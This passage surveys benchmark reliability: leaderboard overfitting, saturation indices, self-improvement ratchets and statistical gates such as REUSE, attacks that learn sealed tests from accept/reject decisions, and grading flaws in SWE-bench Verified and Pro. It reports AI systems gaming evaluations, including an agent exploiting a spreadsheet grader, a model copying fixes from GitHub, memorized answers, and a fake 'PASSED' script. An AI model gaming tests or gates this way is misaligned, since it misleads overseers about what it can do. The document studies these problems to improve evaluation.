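In a second experiment, the agents learned only whether each new model had beaten the record. On all eight datasets, they did at least as well on fresh data as agents that saw exact scores. Restricting the feedback also gives a tighter guarantee. With 50 attempts and a limit of seven improvements, there are about 14 million ways to reach the seventh improvement, so with 5,000 validation examples the error is at most 4.7 points. The observed gaps on the five classification tasks were no larger than 1.9 points. Because hiding exact scores did not hurt these agents' performance, the Ladder's restrictions look more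 practical for a company's internal tests.

Bertran, Roth and Wu also provoked overfitting by giving agents the validation examples and telling them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on fresh data. A 128-token summary was not enough to reproduce any of these 38 inflated results, and it was also not enough for 6 of the other 64. Reproduction is therefore a promising check for blatant misuse, but the experiment did not cover subtler forms. The check also relies on the language model not having memorised the validation data during training.

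### How far the result carries to language models

A ranking holds when a change affects all models about equally, as the harder photos did, but it may not hold when a change helps some models more than others. ImageNet researchers mostly trained their models on the same images, whereas developers of language models choose their own training data.

A developer who knows that customers look at MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, can add similar exam questions to the training data without including any from the test. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" and distinguish it from contamination because they don't consider it malpractice. It can still make one family of models look better than another that was trained less on the task.

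On MMLU, newer models scored higher than older models trained with the same amount of computation. After Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues adjusted for training on the test task, old and new models followed the same trend. A new test set like the one made for ImageNet would not reveal this problem, because a model trained on exam questions will also do well on new ones.

One remedy is to give every model the same task-specific training before the test. According to *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026), this makes comparisons more consistent, but results on reasoning tasks depend heavily on which training set the evaluator picks. Suitable data may also not exist. For example, the training data supplied with MMLU mostly covers reading comprehension, while the test covers general knowledge.

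For language models, the closest counterpart to the ImageNet replication was GSM1k, a set of new problems written in the style of GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) compared models' scores on the two sets. Some families of models did clearly worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time lost little, and such uneven losses can change a ranking. Grade-school arithmetic no longer challenges leading models, so GSM1k now matters mainly as an early example of the method.

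Rankings also become unreliable when a benchmark is saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together for it to separate them. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 language benchmarks. They divided the gap between the scores of the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error to get a ratio, R, and used exp(−R²) as an index that approaches 1 as the gap disappears. They rated 29 of the 60 benchmarks as highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

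That count depends on an unusual choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who calculated the standard error with the square root of the number of questions to stop very large benchmarks from dominating. If a benchmark has 10,000 questions and the first model scores 90% and the fifth 88%, their method treats it as having 100 questions and gives an index of 0.82, which counts as highly saturated. With the full 10,000 questions, the gap is about 4.5 standard errors and the index is practically zero. When they repeated the analysis with full question counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little.

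The index also has no term for how close scores are to the maximum, so a high value can mean that the leading models are stuck at the same low level. When scores are near the maximum, a high value may be good news if the models have mastered the task.

Older benchmarks were more often saturated (55% of those over five years old, compared with 43% of those under two), but the difference was not statistically significant. In a joint analysis of many factors, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, because more questions mean a smaller standard error.

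Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks, and advise against relying on secrecy alone. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy makes no difference. Secrecy also would not prevent saturation if models were really getting better at the task.

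## Self-improving agents that keep only changes that raise a score

Developers of image classifiers designed each new model themselves, which limited how often they reused the same test. Software can now run the whole cycle, with a language model proposing changes such as new instructions, different code or more training. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement because, in its strongest form, the improved system also proposes the next change.

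The simplest version is a benchmark ratchet:

1. Score the current system on a fixed set of tasks.
2. Ask a language model for several changes.
3. Score each changed system on the same tasks.
4. If the best of them beats the current system, put it in the current system's place. Otherwise keep the current system.
5. Report the scores to the language model and return to step 2.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) identifies three sources of false promotions in such a loop. Suppose the test has 2,000 tasks, and each proposed change alters the result on 10% of them without making the system better or worse overall. The difference between the scores before and after a change then has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points.

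- **Choosing the best of several.** With eight such changes in a round, the highest-scoring one will look about one point better than the current system.
- **Testing many times.** Over 200 rounds the loop makes 1,600 comparisons. Even if it only accepted results that luck produces 5% of the time, about 80 worthless changes would pass.
- **Adapting to earlier results.** The language model builds on changes that scored well, so it accumulates features that happen to suit these 2,000 tasks. The majority-vote attack on leaderboards does this deliberately.

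Using new tasks in every round would prevent the adaptation but not the other two problems. Standard statistical corrections for those two make each test stricter as the number of tests grows. But these corrections, like the error limit for fixed leaderboard submissions, do not cover candidates that depend on earlier results.

### REUSE

Sun and colleagues designed a gate called REUSE that lets a loop use the same test set throughout a run. The user chooses an error level. If it is 5%, there is at least a 95% probability that every change REUSE promotes during the run raises the system's expected score on new tasks from the same population.

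This guarantee needs two assumptions. First, the test set must be a random sample of tasks that is independent of everything the search starts with, including the initial system and any development data. Contamination would violate this assumption, because the initial system would already depend on the test set. Second, the test set may influence the search only through promotion decisions. REUSE reports to the language model which candidate it promoted, if any, but never reveals a test score or a list of failed tasks. The model can use separate development data without restriction. REUSE therefore reveals less than the Ladder, which publishes the score of each new record.

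REUSE compares a candidate with the current system using a paired sign test. Both systems attempt the same tasks, and the test counts only those that one system passes and the other fails. If the candidate is no better than the current system, it passes each counted task with a probability of at most one half. The p-value is therefore the chance that tossing a fair coin once per counted task gives at least as many heads as the candidate has passes. If the systems differ on 200 tasks, a single test at the 5% level requires the candidate to pass at least 113 of them.

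A loop needs a stricter standard, which REUSE derives from the tree of possibilities that Hardt and Recht used for leaderboards. Each branch of the tree is a possible sequence of promotion decisions. Once the starting point and the language model's random choices are fixed, the systems on every branch are fixed too, and the test data affect only which branch the search follows. The sign test is therefore valid for every comparison in the tree, and REUSE divides its error budget among all of them, including the many that are never made.

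In round t, after p promotions, the budget for one comparison is

δ = α × 1/(t(t + 1)) × 1/((p + 1)(p + 2)) ÷ (C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)),

where α is the error level and K is the number of candidates per round. The two fractions share out the budget over rounds and over numbers of promotions, and each adds up to 1. C(t − 1, p) counts the ways to choose which earlier rounds ended in a promotion. Each of those promotions could have gone to any of K candidates, and there are K candidates to test now, which gives K^(p + 1).

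With an error level of 0.05 and eight candidates, each comparison in round 1 is allotted an error probability of 0.05 × 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 8, or about 0.0016. By round 10, after two promotions, there are 36 possible pairs of promotion rounds and 64 possible pairs of winners. With eight current candidates, that makes 18,432 comparisons, each allotted about two in a billion.

The smallest improvement that REUSE can reliably detect is roughly

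√(2d × ln(2/δ) / n),

where n is the number of tasks and d is the share of tasks on which the two systems differ. For 2,000 tasks and a difference on 10% of them, this is 2.7 points in round 1 and 4.5 points in round 10. The budget has shrunk by a factor of about 760,000, but the formula depends on its logarithm, so the required improvement has grown only 1.7 times. To keep the requirement at 2.7 points in round 10, the test would need about 5,800 tasks.

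The formula is an approximation for large tests. REUSE uses half of each budget for the sign test and, in Sun and colleagues' settings, the other half for estimating the size of the improvement. The exact sign test therefore requires 123 wins out of 200 in round 1, a measured gain of 2.3 points, and 143 in round 10, a measured gain of 4.3 points.

These thresholds are demanding for a mature benchmark. They would be twice as high on a test with 500 tasks, the size of SWE-bench Verified, where many new records in 2025 beat the previous one by less than a point. REUSE would reject many small but real improvements, so a developer would need a much larger test or larger gains from each change.

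### How often the ratchet was wrong

Sun and colleagues tried REUSE on tabular classification, with a program that used measurements such as elevation and soil type to predict whether a patch of forest had a certain type of tree cover. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes to the program's settings. They ran every method with 30 random seeds for each of two test set sizes, 2,000 and 10,000 records.

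Sun and colleagues estimated each change's true effect on another 50,000 records that no method could access. They counted a promotion as false if the change did not raise accuracy on these records. They also measured the optimism gap, which is the improvement on the reused test minus the improvement on fresh data.

REUSE was compared with seven other methods, including Best-of-K, the plain ratchet. The SICA-style and DGM-style methods imitate two coding agents that modify themselves, and Elite and Niche-elite draw on AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind. These five methods all promote the candidate with the largest gain in test score, but they differ in which version they modify next. The PACE-style method requires each gain to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The Bonferroni-style method divides the 5% equally among the run's 1,600 possible comparisons.

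| Method | False promotions (2,000 records) | Optimism gap (2,000) | Final gain on fresh data (2,000) | False promotions (10,000 records) | Optimism gap (10,000) | Final gain on fresh data (10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-K | 75 of 390 | 0.43 | 7.04 | 71 of 426 | 0.15 | 7.19 |
| SICA-style | 72 of 370 | 0.34 | 6.36 | 62 of 376 | 0.14 | 6.56 |
| DGM-style | 34 of 193 | 0.06 | 3.89 | 18 of 217 | 0.01 | 4.03 |
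| Elite | 89 of 429 | 0.47 | 6.72 | 59 of 410 | 0.16 | 6.85 |
| Niche-elite | 71 of 370 | 0.40 | 6.46 | 44 of 373 | 0.13 | 6.37 |
| PACE-style | 4 of 193 | 0.31 | 6.45 | 3 of 243 | 0.10 | 7.23 |
| Bonferroni-style | 0 of 38 | 0.21 | 2.35 | 0 of 194 | 0.10 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 0.05 | 7.02 | 0 of 177 | 0.06 | 7.19 |

*Promotions are totals over 30 runs. Gaps and gains are averages in percentage points.*

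Almost a fifth of best-of-K's promotions were false on the smaller test, yet it ended with a gain of 7.04 points, about the same as REUSE's 7.02. A loop can therefore make good progress even when its record of which changes helped is misleading. The worst of these false promotions lowered performance by 0.89 points, and later rounds could make up for such losses. The reused test overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points, but the list of individual improvements was much less reliable. Of the 13 improvements recorded in an average run, two or three had no benefit or did harm. This matters if a developer wants to know which changes worked, for example to use them in another system.

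Increasing the test size to 10,000 records reduced best-of-K's optimism gap to 0.15 points, but best-of-K still made 71 false promotions. A rule that accepts any positive difference will keep accepting changes that have no real effect, however large the test is.

REUSE's good result came partly from the sign test and partly from improving drafts before testing them. It improved each draft on 20,000 development records and submitted it to the test set only occasionally, about four times per run in follow-up experiments. Each promotion therefore added about 2.2 points on average, compared with 0.5 for best-of-K. The other methods also gave their language model development results, but they chose every promotion on the test set. When Sun and colleagues had REUSE test a candidate in every round, it still made no false promotions, but it made only 30 promotions in 30 runs with the smaller test.

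The experiment also gives little evidence that adaptation caused many of the errors. The Bonferroni-style method does not protect against adaptation, yet it made no false promotions. The PACE-style method, which also lacks a correction for multiple tests, made only four on the smaller test. Ordinary significance testing removed nearly all the false promotions here, so the case for REUSE's extra strictness rests mainly on theory. A more capable language model with hundreds of detailed scores might adapt to the test more effectively than a 7-billion-parameter model adjusting a few settings.

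REUSE also calculates a lower bound on the total improvement, using only the reused test. With 2,000 records, the better of its two bounds averaged 3.1 points, while the gain on fresh data was 7.0. With 10,000 records, the bound averaged 5.3 points and the gain was 7.2. A developer with 2,000 records and no fresh data could therefore defend a claim of about three points, less than half of the real improvement.

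Sun and colleagues modelled best-of-K on the selection rule in *Automated researchers can mitigate well-characterized alignment failures* (2026), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner of Anthropic. They also cite it for the risk that a higher score reflects adaptation to the benchmark. Their forest experiment tests the rule in a different setting, so it does not estimate how well the changes found by Anthropic's automated researchers work on new tasks.

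### What a holdout adds

A simpler precaution is to let the agent learn from one set of tasks and choose between versions on another. Nguyen, Nguyen and Vuong (2026) tested this in *Recursive Self-Evolving Agents via Held-Out Selection* with RSEA, an agent that rewrites its own notes while the underlying language model stays the same. The notes contain a general strategy, a list of skills and step-by-step procedures. In each generation, the agent attempts practice tasks, rewrites its notes and attempts a separate set of validation tasks. RSEA saves the new notes as its best version only if they score higher than the previous best on the validation tasks.

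Nguyen and colleagues also ran a version that chose its notes by their score on the practice tasks, without using the separate tasks. The benchmark was ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based simulation.

| Agent | Score on the tasks used for selection | Score on new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | n/a | 63.6% |
| Notes chosen on practice tasks | 100% | 66.7% |
| Notes chosen on separate tasks | not reported | 67.3% |

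Without a holdout, the agent's recorded score was 33 points higher than its score on new tasks. But it scored only 0.6 points lower on new tasks than the version with a holdout. As with best-of-K, the developer got a useful agent but overestimated how good it was.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that the holdout matters more when new notes make the agent worse. Dynamic Cheatsheet, a rival method that keeps rewriting its notes without such a check, scored 0.14 on the simulated shopping benchmark WebShop, while an agent without notes scored 0.43. RSEA's check rejected every set of notes on WebShop, which left the agent unchanged. The two methods also differ in how they write notes, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the check. Still, a rule that can fall back on the original agent should prevent many large drops like this one.

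The protection holds only on the validation tasks, so it is weaker than Nguyen and colleagues suggest when they argue in their introduction that such a loop "cannot do worse than not evolving at all". For ALFWorld, they had 30 development tasks to divide between practice and validation, so a single validation task could change the validation score by more than three points. They also reused these tasks in every generation. They acknowledge in their limitations section that a small validation set does not guarantee safety on new tasks.

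In *EvoSkill v2*, Huang, Nama and Alzubi (2026) remove the gate because validation scores are noisy. Their company, Sentient Labs, develops a system that writes instruction files for coding agents. They examined two rival systems that keep new instructions only if the instructions pass a score check. In the runs they examined, every rejection depended on at most two tasks in a set of 19 to 57. When their own agent attempted each task three times, between 7% and 53% of tasks had mixed results, depending on the benchmark and the version. Another round of attempts could therefore have reversed any of the rejections.

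EvoSkill v2 keeps every revision and saves the earlier versions, so that a later revision can undo a bad one. Huang and colleagues test the last version on held-out tasks. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the instructions it produced led to 126 passes in 312 attempts, compared with 102 passes for the better of the two other systems. These are the developer's own results, and the systems differ in other important ways, including how much information they give the model that writes the instructions.

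Comparing the last version with the one that had the best validation score is more direct, but the two differed in only two of six runs. In one, the version with the best validation score passed 15 fewer held-out attempts than the last version, and in the other it passed one more. Two runs are too few to show that removing the gate helps, but Huang and colleagues are right that a gate can both accept harmful changes and reject useful ones. The Bonferroni-style method, for example, made no false promotions on the smaller forest test but gained only 2.35 points.

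### A rising score with falling performance

REUSE and RSEA both protect against improvements that disappear on new tasks from the same benchmark. A change can also produce a real, lasting gain in the benchmark score while making the system worse at what its developer wants.

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) prove that this can happen at every step of a ratchet. They start with an idealised gate that judges programs by their true performance, with no limit on how long a program may run. Such a gate cannot accept every improvement and reject everything else. For any gate that always reaches a decision, there is a program that runs the gate on itself, then fails if the gate accepts it and works if the gate rejects it.

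A time limit removes this paradox. The gate tests every candidate for the full time allowed, so a candidate that runs the gate inside itself cannot finish in time. But the test then covers only what a candidate does before the time runs out.

Moser and colleagues use this blind spot to construct a series of updates. The first program solves every task correctly but slightly too slowly to count. Each update speeds up one correct answer enough to count and turns another slow but correct answer into a wrong one. With ten tasks, the results are as follows:

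| Accepted updates | Correct in time | Correct but too slow | Wrong | Benchmark score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

In general, with 2k tasks, the benchmark score rises from 0 to k while the true score falls from 2k to k. The ratchet accepts every update because each one raises the benchmark score. Nobody is trying to cheat. There is also no sampling error, so neither a larger test nor a sign test would help.

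The proof shows only that such a series is possible. A developer may also have good reason to count a very slow answer as a failure. Such a series matters when a time limit exists only to keep testing costs down, such as a 20-minute limit on tasks for which users would gladly wait an hour. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing the system with a longer limit, which would reveal the lost answers.

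Faulty scoring can have the same effect. Huang and colleagues report that an earlier version of their EvoSkill system found that the grader for a spreadsheet benchmark did not recalculate formulas, and it wrote an instruction that exploited this. They now use a grader that recalculates every formula. Separate validation tasks would not have exposed the problem if the same grader had scored them.

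### Losses after a further update

A gate usually measures a system's performance immediately after a change. An update to a model's own weights also affects the training examples the model produces for the next update and how the model responds to them. Dutta, Sneha and colleagues (2026) therefore asked in *Third Eye* whether an update that looks acceptable still looks acceptable after one more update.

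The researchers used five language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. In each of 64 runs, a model attempted mathematics or programming problems, corrected some of its failures and trained on the corrections that passed an automatic check. This produced three candidate updates per run. Each candidate then generated new corrections and was updated again. The researchers repeated this step three times. They selected candidates on one set of questions and measured the results on another. Their overall measure was the average change in accuracy on three kinds of questions: the kind the model had trained on, related but different problems, and unrelated general knowledge.

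| Model | Change after the selected update | Change after one further update |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | −0.36 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +0.28 | −3.16 |
| SmolLM3-3B | −3.41 | −7.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.44 | −1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.42 | −5.92 |

*Average change in percentage points from the original model.*

In Dutta and colleagues' planned joint comparison of Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, the selected update had almost no effect on average at first (+0.02 points), but the further update reduced average performance by 1.78 points (95% interval 0.68 to 2.88). Most of this drop came from Llama-3.2-3B. SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.1-8B were already clearly worse after the first update and then declined further, while the result for Qwen3-8B was inconclusive.

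The first update looked harmless partly because the results were for the selected candidate. Across all three candidates in the joint comparison, it lowered the score by an average of 0.69 points. Formatting may also explain some of the later loss, since the share of Llama-3.2-3B's mathematics answers from which the scorer could not extract a number rose from 4.5% to 10.2%.

These results do not show that the first update caused the later loss. Dutta and colleagues ran control experiments with fewer training steps, more corrections, and corrections from different versions of the model, but did not find a cause. The second update might have done the same damage without the first. A ratchet would also have tested the second update and might have rejected it, but the experiment applied it regardless.

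The most useful comparison for a gate is with the original model. Dutta and colleagues tried a rule that accepted the selected update only if it improved accuracy on the target problems and did not reduce either of the other two scores. The rule accepted about 22% of the selected updates and avoided most of the damage. After the further update, though, the models under this rule were on average 0.27 points worse than if they had never changed, with an interval of −0.80 to 0.21 that includes zero.

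### Sealed audits

A sealed audit keeps the test tasks, and usually the detailed results, away from the system that is trying to improve. Mittal and Gupta make a strong claim for one such audit in the title of their 2026 paper, *Signed compression progress on a sealed audit is Goodhart-resistant*. Sun and colleagues criticize the wider group of methods in which they place it, arguing that these methods typically treat candidates as independent of the test data, or restrict feedback without counting the information that accept-or-reject decisions reveal.

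The objection is serious because an optimizer can learn about a sealed test from those decisions alone. Sun and colleagues prove this with an attack on a family of gates that apply a threshold to the measured gain:

1. Give a candidate a small real improvement and a random quirk that helps on some tasks and hurts on others, with no overall effect.
2. Choose the size of the improvement so that the candidate passes only if its quirk happens to suit the test set.
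3. After each promotion, make a note of the quirk.
4. Once there are enough of them, submit a candidate whose only change is to strengthen all the noted quirks together.

The last candidate is no better than the current system, but it scores high because each of its quirks suits the sealed tasks. Every earlier promotion may have been a real improvement. On large enough tests, the attack almost certainly succeeds unless the gate requires much stronger evidence as promotions accumulate. Requiring a fixed amount of additional evidence for each promotion is not enough if the attacker has enough rounds.

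REUSE's requirements grow at about the rate the proof shows is necessary. The proof uses fractional scores and precisely chosen improvements, so it does not establish how strict a pass/fail benchmark needs to be. An ordinary language model is also unlikely to carry out this attack by accident. But the proof rules out the general claim that a test resists optimization simply because nobody can see it.

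Moser and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about gates whose code is hidden. An attacker who can't see the code can't construct the program that defeats the gate, but that program still exists, and the gate's decisions can help the attacker predict the gate's behaviour. Sealing an audit does not fix faults in its scoring either, such as a time limit that excludes slow but correct answers.

Sealing the test therefore makes overfitting harder, but the strength of the evidence depends on how often the developer uses the result. If the developer opens the test once, after the search has ended, the ordinary sign test is valid and 113 wins out of 200 are enough to pass. If the developer uses the test to make decisions in every round, they have to account for all those decisions, and under REUSE's rule 113 wins would not pass even in round 1.

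## Two SWE-bench versions that OpenAI stopped recommending

Sealing a test or correcting for repeated use does not fix incorrect grading. SWE-bench, a family of coding benchmarks, had this problem on a large scale. OpenAI created a cleaned-up version called SWE-bench Verified in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. It recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that recommendation five months later.

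### How a task works

The original SWE-bench appeared in 2023 with 2,294 problems. The first models to take it included GPT-4 and Claude 2, according to *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (2026). Each problem begins with an issue, which is a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub. An AI agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the code from before the fix, and has to write a patch, meaning a change to the code. Two sets of tests that the agent never sees then decide the result:

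- Some tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix.
- Regression tests pass both before and after the original fix, and show whether the patch broke something else.

The agent gets credit only if every test passes.

The tests come from the change that originally resolved the issue. Programmers wrote them to check that fix, so they may reject other fixes that work equally well. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django, a toolkit for building websites. A date field crashed when a request contained a very large year, month or day, and the issue's only stated requirement was that it stop crashing. The hidden test requires the field to return exactly "0-0-0". A programmer could sensibly return the submitted values instead, as the field already does for other invalid dates, but this fix would fail the test.

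OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified to remove such tasks. It had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems for overly specific tests, vague descriptions and tests that could fail because of the computer's set-up. OpenAI kept 500 of the problems.

### The audit of February 2026

Scores on Verified rose quickly at first and then slowed. In the six months before the audit, the best score went from 74.9% to 80.9%, a gain of 30 tasks. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks.

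OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82:

- **Tests that were too strict (about 49 tasks).** One issue asked a diagram tool to show the types of a program's variables. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the issue never mentions, so a working solution with a different function name fails.
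- **Tests for features nobody had asked for (about 26 tasks).** One original change fixed three separate bugs in a mathematics library. The task describes only one of them, but the tests check all three.
- **Other flaws (about 7 tasks).**

The 82 tasks make up 16.4% of the full set of 500, but the true share of flawed tasks could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. The 59.4% rate should not be applied to the full set, since OpenAI chose tasks that a model often failed, and faulty tests cause failures. Aggarwal and Hu later checked the whole set and flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 submissions solved, but only 5% of those that at least 90% of these submissions solved.

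If no honest solution could pass the 82 flawed tasks, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, 2.7 points above the record at the time. This limit is approximate because agents can pass some of these tasks by guessing what the tests require. But as scores approach it, further gains depend more and more on matching the original programmer's arbitrary choices.

### Signs that models had seen the answers

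OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. These tasks were worth 6.2 points, about as much as the record score had risen in six months. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django added this parameter around version 4.1. A programmer working on the issue at the time could not have read about the parameter in the release notes, because that version had not been released.

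OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview. GPT-5 had the task description, the original fix and the tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns to find out what information each model had about the task. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not disclosed too much in the strongest cases.

For some tasks, all three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task description. Gemini produced both from just a task's identification number. OpenAI published examples but didn't say how many tasks were affected, so it is unclear how much of any model's score came from memory.

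Contamination distorts scores most where the tests are too strict, because a model that has memorized the original fix can reproduce details missing from the task description. OpenAI concluded that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark in training. That is plausible for the last few points, but the evidence does not show that the earlier, larger gains came from memorization.

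### Checks by outside researchers

OpenAI sells models that compete on this benchmark, and it chose which tasks to audit based on its own model's failures. But it also created Verified and reported contamination in its own models, so its findings were not simply self-serving. Outside researchers have since found many of the same faults.

Aggarwal and Hu, of Purdue University, had two language models read each task's description and tests, and flagged a task if both models predicted that the tests would reject some reasonable, correct fix. They flagged 117 of the 500 tasks, or 23%. Among tasks that earlier human reviews had classified, the method flagged 89% of those with overly strict tests and 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the method's accuracy on borderline tasks is unknown.

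The top 30 submissions solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks might have been harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests for those tasks and regraded 2,186 failed patches, 61% of which then passed. They also made the model loosen sound tests, and 29% of the failed patches on those tasks passed. Loosening therefore lets some bad patches pass, but it had a much larger effect on the flagged tasks.

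If every patch that newly passes the looser tests were correct, each of the top 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or up to 12 points, and 28 of them would change rank. Aggarwal and Hu treat these gains as an upper limit because some of those patches may still be wrong.

Their check is not fully independent of the companies either. The two judges were Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and Claude also loosened the tests.

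Other tests on Verified are too weak. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that wrote stricter tests and found that about 20% of the accepted patches from the top 30 submissions failed them. At that rate, a system that scored 75% would lose 15 points. OpenAI's audit was likely to miss this problem because it left out the tasks that o3 consistently passed.

When a score serves as a gate, it matters whether the score is too high or too low. For a customer choosing a coding tool, a score that is too high is the bigger risk. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, and there a score that is too low may be more serious, because a model could seem to need fewer safeguards than it does.

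Many people still use Verified. *TestJack* (October 2026) calls it the de facto standard for evaluating coding agents. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still describes how the research organisation runs it, using 484 of the 500 tasks. In February 2026, Epoch AI made major changes to its scaffold, the software through which a model reads and edits code, so scores from before and after the changes may not be comparable.

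### SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks from 11 code repositories in Python, Go and JavaScript/TypeScript. The tasks tend to require larger changes than Verified's, and people wrote additional requirements for each one. OpenAI recommended Pro because its contamination probe found fewer and milder cases there than in Verified, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks, which OpenAI then reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks (27.4%). In the other, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 (34.1%). The filter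 covered the whole set, unlike the February audit, so these percentages apply to all the public tasks, but they probably leave out any faults the filter missed.

The faults included tests that were too strict, descriptions that omitted requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that accepted incomplete work. This last fault was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agents.

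A score of 80.3% means about 587 solved tasks. If 200 tasks were broken, only 531 were sound, so at least 56 of the solved tasks were broken. If 249 were broken, at least 105 of the solved tasks were. Some of these solutions may still have been correct, because "broken" includes tasks whose tests accept correct solutions but would also accept incomplete ones.

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) reproduced the results that OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4. This supports OpenAI's account of how many tasks the model passed, but does not show that the tests were correct.

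The benchmark's developers have largely accepted the criticism. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) presents a revised version by Reflection AI and Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark. The team repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. Most of the repairs changed the grading software or added missing requirements to the descriptions. A second engineer, who had not seen the original task or its fix, then had to solve each task from its revised description.

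Estimates of the number of faulty tasks vary widely because researchers use different criteria. *One to More, More to One* (2026), which has the lowest figure in the table, excluded a task only when someone had published evidence about that task.

| Source | Tasks | Share of 731 | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *One to More, More to One* | 113 | 15% | Published evidence of a fault in the individual task |
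| OpenAI, agents and a researcher | 200 | 27% | Broken task |
| OpenAI, engineers | 249 | 34% | Broken task |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 258 | 35% | Tests that reject some reasonable fix |
| Dan and colleagues | 480 | 66% | Any repair specific to the task, or removal |

Of the 113 exclusions in the first row, 112 came from another public audit and one from OpenAI's. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish the content, responses and scores for each task wherever law and ethics allow. Outsiders could then check whether two audits with similar totals had found fault with the same tasks.

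Dan and colleagues also found that agents could pass without solving the problem. One frontier model copied solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks that it had passed. After the team blocked access to the site, it passed only 237 of them, and the loss of 114 tasks is equivalent to 15.6 points on the full benchmark. The old grading software also ran on the same virtual machine as the agent. To demonstrate the problem, the team wrote a program that received full credit without changing the code, by replacing Python with a script that printed "PASSED".

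V2 blocks internet access and grades each patch on a clean copy of the system. Claude Opus 5 solved all but four of the 642 remaining tasks, or 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%. The new score may slightly favour some models, because one of V2's two audits looked for faults in tasks that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 had failed. The team limited this bias by keeping the hidden tests almost entirely unchanged and having engineers check the new descriptions. It could not rule out that models remember the public fixes, which are older than the models.

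### What a fresh test set would cure

The two benchmarks suffered from four different problems. Making new tasks by the same method would help with some of them.

| Problem | Effect on the score | Would new tasks of the same kind help? |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | Too high for models that remember the fix | Yes, until the new tasks enter training data |
| Wrong scoring | Too low if tests reject good patches, too high if they accept bad ones | No |
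| Narrow coverage | A poor guide to other kinds of work | No |
| Saturation | Little difference between the best systems | Only if the new tasks are harder |

SWE-bench Pro is close to an experiment on this question. Its developers used different repositories but again took tasks and tests from past code changes. OpenAI found less contamination, but many tests still rejected correct solutions. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found the same fault in SWE-Gym, a collection of coding tasks that developers use for training. According to its audit, the tests would reject valid fixes in 1,091 of 2,265 tasks (48%). Reviewers had to support each suspected error by running an alternative fix, and models from two companies agreed on 963 of the tasks.

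Better scoring requires checking the tests against several independent solutions. To cover skills such as designing a system or maintaining it over months, a benchmark needs different tasks, because even a flawless set of GitHub issues would measure little of those skills. OpenAI now favours new benchmarks written by experienced developers, and has also recommended keeping the tasks private, which reduces contamination. However, private tests can be just as strict as public ones.

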